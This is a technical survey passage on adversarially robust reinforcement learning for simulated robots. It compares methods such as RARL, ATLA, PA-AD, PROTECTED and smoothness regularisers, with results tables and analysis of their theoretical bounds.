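Someone using RARL has to decide where on the body the forces act. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoided this choice by letting the adversary interfere with the agent's action. A single number α sets its strength, in one of two ways:

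- Probabilistic version: the environment executes the agent's action a with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action b with probability α.
- Noisy version: the environment always executes the blend (1 − α)a + αb.

Suppose α = 0.1, the agent chooses a torque of 0.5 for a joint, and the adversary chooses −1. In the probabilistic version, the joint receives 0.5 on about 90% of steps and −1 on the rest. In the noisy version, it receives 0.35 on every step. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a robot that is heavier than expected.

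The probabilistic version is easier to solve than the noisy one. It always has a deterministic optimal policy, and it makes no difference which player commits to a policy first. Tessler and colleagues proved that an exact algorithm for it converges. In each round, the algorithm finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction β towards its best one-step response. Each round multiplies the largest error in the value function by at most 1 − β(1 − γ). The proof does not cover the noisy version, where the agent may have to randomise its actions, or neural networks. Tessler and colleagues call their deep version, built on DDPG, a heuristic.

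They tuned this version on Hopper with masses the agent had not encountered in training. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while small changes to its settings altered the noisy version's results unpredictably. With the chosen settings, both versions beat plain DDPG on most other robots, even without perturbations. On the inverted pendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for a task that leaves little room for error.

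In one experiment, they kept the robust learning update but collected the training data without the adversary's interference. The noisy version still improved nearly as much, so its agents seem to have gained more from the changed update than from experiencing the interference. The probabilistic version needed both the update and the interference.

### Several adversaries instead of one

An agent that trains against a single adversary may overfit to that adversary's behaviour. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary applies wind from the north or south. If the adversary always applies a north wind in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there, and it may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction.

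Swapping adversaries between training runs tested whether agents were robust only to the adversary they had trained with. Agents trained with one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs that had the same strength limit. High reward at the end of training was therefore weak evidence of robustness. Agents trained with three adversaries, one drawn at random for each episode, did well against all of them.

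Vinitsky and colleagues also measured rewards under changed physics. In their training, the adversary adds up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. The "mass and friction" rows below average over a grid of torso masses and friction levels. Both are scaled by 0.7 to 1.3 for Hopper. For the other robots, mass is scaled by 0.5 to 1.5 and friction by 0.1 to 0.9. The "held-out" rows apply extreme friction to individual body parts. The last column shows domain randomisation, which trains the agent on masses and frictions drawn at random from the grid's range. All agents use PPO, and each figure is a mean over ten seeds.

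| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
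| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The held-out rows are the fairer comparison, since Vinitsky and colleagues used the mass and friction grid to choose their training settings. Training against a population of adversaries helps greatly on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. A single adversary nearly doubles Hopper's held-out reward but slightly lowers its reward on the grid, a weaker result than Pinto and colleagues reported. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto's hand-picked force points explain the gap. Domain randomisation, which uses no adversary, does best on Hopper and Ant. It failed on HalfCheetah because its friction range led the agent to specialise in low friction at the expense of other values. With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5, it was the most robust method on HalfCheetah too.

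### How alternating training can go wrong

Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), studied RARL on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The state follows x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Cw_t, where u is the agent's control and w is the adversary's disturbance. The agent minimises the sum of Qx² + R_u u² − R_w w² over time, and the adversary maximises it. Both policies are linear, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so training only has to find two numbers, K and L. Each step multiplies the state by A − BK − CL, and the state decays to zero only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1.

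In their example the multiplier is 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L, and the equilibrium is at K ≈ −5.50 and L ≈ 0.88. Alternating training can miss it in two ways:

- Start from K = −4.6 and L = 0. The multiplier is 0.63, so the system is stable without an adversary. When the adversary trains against this K, L keeps rising. Beyond about 2.47 the multiplier exceeds 1, and the state grows without limit.
- Start from K = −6.6, which is stable even against the worst adversary. The adversary's best response is L ≈ −2.56, and the multiplier is then −0.65. But when the agent trains against that fixed L, K rises until the system becomes unstable.

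The second failure occurs because the adversary is penalised for using force, and in a zero-sum game that penalty counts as the agent's gain, even though the agent is meant to keep the system stable. At L = −2.56 the penalty is about 13.6x² per step, while the agent's own cost is (1 + K²)x². Once K rises above about −3.55, the penalty exceeds the cost, and the agent benefits from letting the state grow.

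Zhang, Hu and Başar used exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot explain either failure. They proved that a different schedule works, in which the adversary is retrained to its best response after each small step by the agent. The agent must start from a policy that remains stable against the worst adversary. They gave a method for turning a merely stable policy into such a starting point. After they applied it to K = −4.6, even simultaneous updates converged.

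RARL normally starts from random weights, which offer no such assurance. However, Pinto and colleagues capped the adversary's force instead of penalising it, so the second failure need not occur in their setting. The linear analysis shows that alternating updates can fail even in an easy problem, but not how often they fail with neural networks, for which there is also no general convergence guarantee.

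### Attempts at repair

With neural networks, the more familiar problem is that the adversary learns too fast. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that learning to knock over an unsteady robot is easier than learning to keep it upright. An overly strong adversary can therefore make training unstable and even reduce the agent's robustness. To address this, they add a stability constraint to the adversary's training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) introduces QARL, which rewards the agent and the adversary for keeping their policies random and makes the adversary more rational as training proceeds.

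In a September 2026 preprint, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues retested several of these methods and identified a further problem in RARL built on SAC. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overrating actions. Disturbances make the estimates differ more, so the lower one becomes too low. Their method, RACER, adds a penalty for this disagreement to QARL. It also lowers the adversary's reward when the robot is already in danger, for instance when its torso is low, so that the adversary gains less reward by attacking then. On a walking task, lowering the reward in this way produced higher and steadier returns than using an adversary that ignored the danger, while encouraging attacks in dangerous states made training much worse.

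Wu and colleagues froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward over five seeds. CAT strengthens the adversary on a fixed schedule, and MixedNE-LD adds noise to the updates to help training escape poor solutions.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
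| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but on Hopper-Stand the spread between seeds is as large as the mean, and on Cartpole-Balance three methods score almost the same. CAT and MixedNE-LD were both proposed as improvements on RARL but score below RARL on all four tasks. Wu and colleagues did not train an adversary against plain SAC, so these figures do not show how much any method improves on an undefended agent.

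### Whether the robustness extends to observation attacks

There is little reason to expect training against forces or altered actions to protect an agent from false observations. In RARL, both players see the true state. If the adversary pushes a walking robot and makes it lean, the robot sees the lean at the next step and can correct it. In an observation attack, the robot may be balanced while its input shows a lean, and correcting for that lean can make it fall.

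In RARL, the HalfCheetah adversary controls six force components and can change the robot's 17 observed numbers only by moving its body, so all the resulting observations are physically possible. An l_∞ attacker can change each number separately and produce combinations of joint angles and speeds that no push would cause. A neural network may respond sharply to such inputs, and RARL training would not correct this flaw because the inputs never occur during training.

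A linear controller has no such hidden sharp responses, so some protection against forces can carry over to errors in what the agent observes. Suppose the agent in Zhang, Hu and Başar's example reads its state with an error of up to δ at every step and no force acts on it. Under the policy that is optimal without an adversary, K ≈ −5.20, the errors can push the state up to 3.7δ from its target. Under the equilibrium policy of the game, they can push it up to 3.2δ, so robustness to forces helps a little. But under K = −6.6, which is also stable against the worst force, the state can end up 4.1δ from its target, because the policy overreacts to each false reading.

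Action-robust training is more closely related to observation attacks, since a false observation does harm only through the action it causes. If no observation in B(s) can shift any component of the agent's action by more than 0.25, every observation attack has the same effect as some attack by Vinitsky's adversary, and an agent that withstands all of that adversary's attacks also withstands the observation attacks. However, action-robust training does nothing to enforce this limit. If a small change in the input can swing a torque from 1 to −1, the change in action is far larger than any the agent trained against. The smoothness regularisers described in later sections are designed to keep the action from changing much.

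The main papers give no direct evidence on whether this training protects agents against observation attacks. Pinto et al., Tessler et al. and Vinitsky et al. evaluated their agents under forces, altered actions and changed physics, but their main experiments include no observation attack. Wu et al. likewise tested RACER against changed physics and a retrained adversary of the kind used in training. In the closest experiment, Pattanaik et al. tested only the opposite direction of transfer, training agents on falsified observations and evaluating them under changed physics.

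## Training against an adversary that learns to falsify observations

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built an adversary that learns by reinforcement learning which false observations to show an agent, and they trained agents against it. This adversary can plan over a whole episode, while gradient attacks on observations are computed by looking only one step ahead. The adversaries in RARL also plan over a whole episode, but they push the robot rather than falsify its observations.

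### The strongest attack as a decision problem

Suppose the agent's policy π is frozen. Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2020 that finding the strongest adversary against it is then an ordinary MDP, in which the adversary makes the decisions:

- The state is the true state s.
- The action is a false observation ŝ from B(s).
- The next state is s′ with probability Σ_a π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).
- The reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

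Once the agent's policy is frozen, the agent is part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Under mild conditions, an MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Every frozen policy therefore has a strongest adversary of this kind, which minimises the agent's return from every state at once.

Let V(s) be the agent's expected return from s under this adversary. It satisfies the following Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

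V(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

In an SA-MDP, ŝ affects only the agent's choice of action. If there are few states and actions, a program can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its starting size after 44 rounds.

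The term γV(s′) makes this adversary plan ahead. Suppose false observations can make a robot either stop or step towards a ledge. Stopping earns 0 and leads to a state worth 10 whether or not the attack continues. Stepping earns 5 and leads to a state worth 20 without an attack but −100 under one. With γ = 0.9, the agent's ordinary Q function gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for stopping and 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 for stepping, so an attack that uses it makes the robot stop. The strongest adversary takes its own later attacks into account, which lowers the value of stepping to 5 + 0.9 × (−100) = −85. It therefore makes the robot step towards the ledge, letting it earn 5, and then sends it over.

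### A gridworld without a neural network

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the attack in a small grid of cells. The agent earns +1 for reaching a target, which ends the episode, and −1 each time it enters a trap. Its policy is a table with one move for each cell, computed exactly without a neural network. Without an adversary, the agent walks to the target.

The adversary may report any of the four cells next to the true one. Suppose the agent stands directly to the left of a trap, where its table entry is "up". From the cell above, the way to the right is clear, so the entry there is "right". If the adversary reports the upper cell, the agent moves right and enters the trap. The strongest adversary chooses such reports at every step, so the agent keeps entering a trap and never reaches the target. Zhang and colleagues give the agent's total reward as −∞, because the penalties never stop.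 With the 0.9 discount they used for training, the return could not fall below −10.

They concluded that an agent can be fragile because its network responds erratically to small input changes, or because its policy fails whenever the agent is slightly wrong about where it is. Making the network smoother addresses the first weakness, but the gridworld agent has only the second.

### Alternating training with learned adversaries

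A robot's observations are continuous, so nobody can solve the Bellman equation by listing every state. Zhang and colleagues instead used PPO to train a second network as the adversary. It takes the true state s and outputs a change Δ, and they clip s + Δ to B(s). The adversary learns from the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't need the agent's weights or gradients. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attack because a trained network only approximates the solution of the MDP.

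Their defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains both networks together:

1. Give the agent and the adversary random initial weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the agent on the adversary's false observations and record (ŝ, a, r, ŝ′) at each step.
3. Update the agent with PPO to raise the reward.
4. Freeze the agent. Run both again and record (s, Δ, −r, s′) at each step.
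5. Update the adversary with PPO on these records.
6. Return to step 2 until the training budget runs out, then discard the adversary and keep the agent.

The adversary learns from records of true states, while the agent learns only from records of the false states it would see during a real attack. Zhang and colleagues made one update to each network per round and did not tune this ratio. They often had to reward the agent for acting more randomly, because an agent under attack otherwise explores too little.

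### Why memory helps

With the adversary frozen in step 2, each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities, so the agent faces a partially observable MDP. This is harder than an ordinary MDP because the best action usually depends on earlier observations and actions as well as the latest observation.

Remembering past observations can help an agent work out its true state. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of numbered cells, its observed position is wrong by at most one cell, and its moves always succeed. If it reads 4, it is in cell 3, 4 or 5. After it moves right, it must be in cell 4, 5 or 6, and a second reading of 4 rules out cell 6. If it moves right again and still reads 4, it must be in cell 5. An agent without memory would only know that it is in cell 3, 4 or 5.

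For the gridworld, Zhang and colleagues used an existing solver for partially observable problems to compute a policy with memory. The policy needed only eight memory states and earned an almost perfect reward under the same adversary. However, that adversary was optimal against the old policy, and they did not train a new one against the policy with memory.

Exact solvers can't handle problems as large as controlling a simulated robot, so Zhang and colleagues gave agents in these problems a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a summary of past inputs from one step to the next. The proof that the strongest adversary needs no memory assumes the agent has none either, so they also gave an LSTM to the adversaries that tested LSTM agents.

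### Results on four simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues attacked each agent in six ways:

- Random noise within the budget.
- The critic attack, based on Pattanaik and colleagues' work.
- Maximal action difference (MAD), a gradient search for the observation that most changes the agent's choice of action.
- Robust Sarsa (RS), which trains a new, more stable Q function for the frozen agent and searches for the observation that leads to the lowest value. They trained 30 of these functions per agent.
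- Snooping, which trains an imitation of the agent on 100 episodes, runs MAD on the imitation and shows the result to the real agent.
- The learned adversary, in 100 to 200 versions with different training settings.

The 21 agents trained with each method were ranked by their lowest reward across random noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS, and only the median agent was then tested against the learned adversaries. This saves a great deal of computing, but the median agent under these four weaker attacks may not be the median under the strongest.

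The table gives the natural reward followed by the reward under the best attack. SA-PPO is PPO with a smoothness regulariser and no adversary network.

| Method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
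| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA with LSTM and regulariser | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

The negative rewards mean that the robot moved backwards. The learned adversary caused this against plain PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, where RS only brought the robot nearly to a halt.

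An LSTM helps an agent little if it has never trained under attack, and on HalfCheetah it made the result slightly worse. Combined with ATLA, it raised the best-attack reward on all four robots. Memory seems to help only when training makes it useful for the agent to compare its observations with each other.

Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their own results it scores below SA-PPO on all four robots. With an LSTM, ATLA scores higher on Hopper and Walker2d and lower on the other two. The gap is widest on Ant, where the adversary and LSTM together raise the reward under attack from −872 to 716, while SA-PPO's regulariser alone raises it to 2,511. Ant has 111 observed numbers, compared with 11 for Hopper and 17 for each of the remaining robots. With more inputs, a network can respond erratically in more ways, and an adversary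 that must choose 111 changes at once is harder to train. Combining the adversary, LSTM and regulariser gives the best results on all four robots, which fits the idea that the adversary and the regulariser correct different weaknesses.

The detailed results also show that the learned attack is some way from optimal. An optimal adversary would do at least as much damage as any other attack with the same budget, but for five of the 28 agents in the full results, RS left a lower reward than the best learned adversary. Four of those five had trained with ATLA. The worst-case reward for these five agents is therefore lower than their reward under the learned attack, and it may be even lower than the table shows.

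ATLA needed 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, while plain PPO needed 2 million. Both used 10 million on Ant. Zhang and colleagues gave no training times in hours. Testing also took a lot of compute, because every reported agent required at least a hundred separately trained adversaries.

### PA-AD: choosing the action first

Zhang and colleagues' adversary has to output a number for every number in the observation. A stack of four Atari frames requires 28,224 of them, although Pong has only six actions. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the work between two parts in an attack called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). The director is a network that learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the agent's behaviour. The actor is a gradient procedure that finds a false observation with that effect.

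If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, the director picks a target action and the actor searches B(s) for the observation that most raises the target's score relative to the others. If the actions are continuous, as in robot control, the actor brings the agent's action as close to the target as it can. If the agent samples its actions, the director chooses a direction in which to shift their probabilities. With three actions at probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the direction (−1, 0, 1) moves probability from the first action to the third. The actor might find an observation that produces 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35.

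The actor always uses the full perturbation budget. Sun and colleagues proved that this does not weaken the attack, because at least one of the strongest attacks always lies at the budget's limit. An optimal director with an exact actor therefore produces an optimal attack. In practice, the actor's search is only approximate, usually a single FGSM step, and the director may not learn the best policy.

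The smaller problem is much easier to learn. Against a DQN playing Pong at an l_∞ budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level, PA-AD lowered the score from 21 to −21. An adversary trained with Zhang and colleagues' method for the same number of steps lowered it only to 20. PA-AD also did more damage to plain PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, reducing the reward on Ant to −2,580. On HalfCheetah it did less damage, reducing the reward to −356, compared with −660 for the older attack. PA-AD needs the agent's gradients, which anyone training their own agent has.

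Training one adversary took about a quarter less time with PA-AD than with the older attack. On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Sun and colleagues measured 3.76 hours instead of 4.88 on Ant and 1.46 instead of 1.92 on Walker2d. PA-AD saves more time by needing fewer attempts. They tried 216 combinations of training settings for each attack on Walker2d. With the older attack, only one combination brought the agent's score below 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. With PA-AD, about a fifth brought it below 2,000. ATLA trains its adversary alongside the agent, using settings from a much smaller search, so the adversary may often be weak.

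Sun and colleagues replaced the adversary in ATLA with PA-AD and called the result PA-ATLA. They compared it with Zhang and colleagues' most robust version of ATLA, which uses an LSTM and a regulariser. Each method did better against the attack it had trained with. ATLA led by 71 to 243 points of reward on the four robots under the older learned attack, but PA-ATLA led by more than 1,000 on every robot under PA-AD. On Ant, PA-ATLA kept a reward of 2,986 under PA-AD, while ATLA kept 220. PA-ATLA was still vulnerable to an attack it had not trained with. On Hopper, the older learned attack reduced its reward to 1,529, compared with 2,521 under PA-AD.

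PA-ATLA also learned faster than ATLA. After 5 million steps on Ant, half the usual number, its reward under PA-AD was 2,403, compared with −18 for ATLA. On the Atari game Bank Heist, its advantage over a smoothness regulariser was small. It scored 862 points to the regulariser's 836 at a budget of 1/255, and 757 to 644 at 3/255.

### PROTECTED: several policies instead of one

An agent trained for the worst case may be too cautious when the attack is weak or absent. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed PROTECTED, a method in which the agent keeps several policies and learns during use which one suits the current attacker. The goal is low regret, which is the total reward the best single policy would have earned over T episodes minus the reward the agent earned.

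Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee low regret against every possible policy within a reasonable number of episodes, even if the adversary can show only one false observation in each state. Their proof relies on the adversary making states with very different rewards and dynamics look alike, so it may not apply when the attack budget is small and rewards and dynamics change smoothly across states.

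They therefore compared the agent only with a small set of K policies and used EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards:

1. Give every policy the same weight.
2. Draw one policy at random according to the weights and use it for a whole episode.
3. Divide the episode's reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, so that rarely used policies are not at a disadvantage.
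4. Raise the policy's weight exponentially with its accumulated score, and return to step 2.

If each of the H steps in an episode gives a reward between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode is at most 2H√(K log K / T). With K = 5 policies and T = 800 episodes, this is about 0.2H, or 20% of the highest possible reward. In experiments, the algorithm did better than this bound suggests, identifying the best policy within 800 episodes against each fixed attacker. Until then the agent may be using a poor policy, which is acceptable if a failed episode only loses points but not if it destroys the robot.

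The set has to contain policies that do well against different attackers. To find a new one, Liu and colleagues train a policy and an attacker together, searching for an attack under which the new policy earns much more reward than any policy already in the set. They train this attacker to find conditions that the existing policies handle badly compared with what is achievable, rather than to do as much harm as possible.

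Liu and colleagues constructed an environment with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies falls short against some attacker. For H = 10, avoiding this shortfall takes at least 1,024 policies. The proven shortfall is only a quarter of one step's maximum reward, however, and on the simulated robots, three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods.

The next table compares these methods at the same budgets as before. Each cell gives the natural reward, then the lowest reward across random noise, RS, Zhang and colleagues' learned attack and PA-AD. The ATLA row again uses the version with an LSTM and a regulariser. WocaR-PPO (2022) learns an estimate of the worst-case return instead of training an adversary.

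| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |
| PROTECTED, five policies | 3,652 / 2,526 | 6,319 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

PROTECTED scores highest in every column, but its lead over WocaR-PPO on Hopper and HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between episodes. The figures are averages over 50 episodes, but adaptation could take hundreds, so they appear to describe an agent that has already found its best policy.

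PROTECTED's large lead on Walker2d is somewhat uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives its median reward there under PA-AD as 4,239 rather than 5,803. The lower figure and its standard deviation are identical to those for WocaR-PPO's best run in the same table, which suggests a copying error. PROTECTED's natural reward on Walker2d is also about 2,000 points higher than the others', so part of its lead comes from walking better in general.

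Liu and colleagues tested whether switching between policies alone explained the gains. They had EXP3 choose among one ATLA, one PA-ATLA and one WocaR-PPO agent. Under PA-AD, this set earned 3,246 on Ant, far below PROTECTED's 4,312, but 4,328 on HalfCheetah, close to PROTECTED's 4,411. A stricter comparison would use five WocaR-PPO agents from separate training runs. The best of the 21 WocaR-PPO runs reached 4,273 on Ant and beat PROTECTED's median on Hopper and HalfCheetah, so some of PROTECTED's advantage may come from having several attempts to choose from.

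Liu and colleagues put the running time at about twice that of PA-ATLA or WocaR-PPO. The first policy takes 5 million steps on Ant and 2.5 million on the other robots. Each later policy starts from the previous one and takes half as many steps as the first, so five policies need 15 million steps on Ant and 7.5 million on the others.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Alternating training is slow partly because each network needs new episodes whenever the other one changes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) presents a "virtual" form of the alternation, VALT-SOFT-SAC, for algorithms that learn from stored steps. It compares the method with QARL, in which the next state depends on both the agent's action and the adversary's, so the two must train in turn. In an observation attack, the next state depends only on the agent's action. A single critic Q(s, a)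 can therefore evaluate both networks, with the agent trained to choose actions with high values and the adversary trained to produce observations that lead to low ones. In principle, both can learn from the same stored steps.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed adversary instead of one that learns. Its method, Adv-PPO, trains agents to find routes without colliding. In each training batch, it replaces some observations with versions perturbed by FGSM or PGD, computed against a frozen, pretrained network, and it adds smoothness regularisers. This avoids the extra computation and instability of training a second learner. The drawback is that the perturbations keep targeting the frozen network's weaknesses while the new agent develops its own. Vinitsky and colleagues also found that agents can overfit to a single adversary even when it keeps learning.

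Adv-PPO also keeps the version of the agent that scores best on a separate set of attacked examples, rather than the one with the highest natural reward. A similar rule could have helped ATLA. Zhang and colleagues tested their Hopper agent at several points in training, and its reward under RS was 3,181 after 80% of the steps but 2,244 at the end.

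## Penalising policies that change under small input changes

In adversarial training, an adversary interferes while the agent is acting, which changes the data the agent learns from. A smoothness regulariser can avoid this by letting the agent act on true observations and adding a penalty to the loss when the policy's output at a recorded state s differs from its output at some nearby observation ŝ in B(s). The agent can therefore still learn what happens when it acts well, which an agent trained under a strong attack may never experience.

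### A bound on the reward lost to an attack

Zhang and colleagues based their penalties on a theorem they published in 2020 about the SA-MDP. The theorem uses the total variation distance between two action distributions. For a finite set of actions, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two distributions give each action. If a policy goes left or right with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at s, and 0.6 and 0.4 at ŝ, the distance is 0.1. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common.

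Let V(s) be the policy's expected return from s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) its expected return under the strongest adversary. The theorem is

max_s [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_TV( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|. The constant α depends on the discount factor and the largest reward, but not on the policy. If no allowed observation changes the agent's action probabilities much, no attack can cost it more than a proportionate amount of reward.

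The proof starts from the fact that an attacked agent behaves in the true environment exactly like an unattacked agent with a different policy, π′(a | s) = π(a | ν(s)). Zhang and colleagues could therefore use an existing bound on how far the returns of two policies can differ. Suppose the two action distributions are never more than D apart. The returns can then differ for two reasons:

- The agent takes different actions in the same state. This costs at most 2D · max |R| per step, and the discounted sum over all steps is 2D · max |R| / (1 − γ).
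- The different actions lead to different states. After t steps, the probabilities of being in each state are at most tD apart. The discounted sum of t over all steps is γ/(1 − γ)², so this costs at most 2D · max |R| · γ/(1 − γ)².

Adding the two terms gives α = 2 max |R| / (1 − γ)². The published constant is smaller because the proof omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the first term. The difference is only 1% at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.5 the published bound can fail. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and false observations give it a 1% chance at each step of switching permanently to −1 per step. Its expected return falls by 0.079, but the published bound on the fall is 0.06. The error does not affect the penalties, which do not use α. In any case, the constant is so large that the theorem is useful for motivating a penalty, but not for predicting how much reward an agent will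 keep.

The theorem also limits only the gap between V and Ṽ, so an agent can satisfy it by performing equally badly with and without an attack. The random policy in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example does exactly this. Its total variation distance is zero and its value is 50 in both cases, while the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 without an attack. The penalty must therefore be balanced against the ordinary objective, and a weight κ sets the balance:

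training loss = ordinary loss + κ · penalty

### Three penalties from one theorem

Total variation is awkward to compute for most distributions, and for some policies it gives no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced it with a different quantity for each of three algorithms, and called the new versions SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN.

For PPO they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. A standard inequality links it to total variation:

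D_TV ≤ √(D_KL / 2)

When PPO controls a robot, it draws each action from a normal distribution. The network outputs the mean μ(s), and the covariance Σ is the same in every state, so a false observation can only move the mean. The KL divergence then reduces to a weighted squared distance between two means, and the penalty is

R_PPO = ½ Σ_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Suppose the action is a single torque with standard deviation σ = 0.5, and the worst observation in B(s) shifts its mean by 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.1² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.02, so the total variation distance is at most √0.01 = 0.1. The exact value is about 0.08. Shifting the mean by 0.2 would quadruple the KL divergence to 0.08 but only double the bound on total variation, so the penalty is disproportionately high for large changes. For the same shift in the mean, the penalty is smaller if the policy's actions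 are more random. At σ = 1, a shift of 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005.

DDPG always outputs one definite action, so torques of 0.20 and 0.21 count as completely different distributions with a total variation distance of 1. To get round this, Zhang and colleagues imagined adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to each action. If the two actions are a small distance d apart, they give the total variation between the noisy versions as approximately √(2/π) · d/σ. This leads to a penalty on the distance between actions:

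R_DDPG = √(2/π) · (1/σ) · Σ_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂

The factor √(2/π) depends on the definition of total variation. Here Zhang and colleagues integrate the full absolute difference between the two densities, which gives a value of up to 2, but their proof of the main theorem uses half of that integral. Under the theorem's definition, the factor should be 1/√(2π). For d = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the formula with √(2/π) gives 0.16, twice the value of 0.08 in the PPO example. This doesn't matter in practice, because κ multiplies the whole penalty and researchers tune κ by experiment.

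A DQN's total variation distance is 0 if its top action stays the same and 1 if it changes. A step function of this kind has no useful gradient, so SA-DQN penalises the margin between Q values. Let a* be the top action at the true state s. The penalty is

R_DQN = Σ_s max{ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} max_{a ≠ a*} [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

Here c is a small positive constant. Suppose c = 0.5 and the worst observation gives a* a value of 4.6 and the next-best action a value of 4.4. The attack fails, but the margin of 0.2 is smaller than c, so the penalty still pushes the two values apart. Once the margin exceeds 0.5, the term stays at −0.5 and no longer affects training. This is almost the same as training a robust image classifier, with a* in place of the correct label.

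None of these penalties depends on what the changed action does, so a harmless wrong move in Pong is penalised as much as one that loses the point. The theorem covers every case by assuming that each changed action might lose the largest possible reward. Training may therefore use some of the network's flexibility to prevent harmless changes in action.

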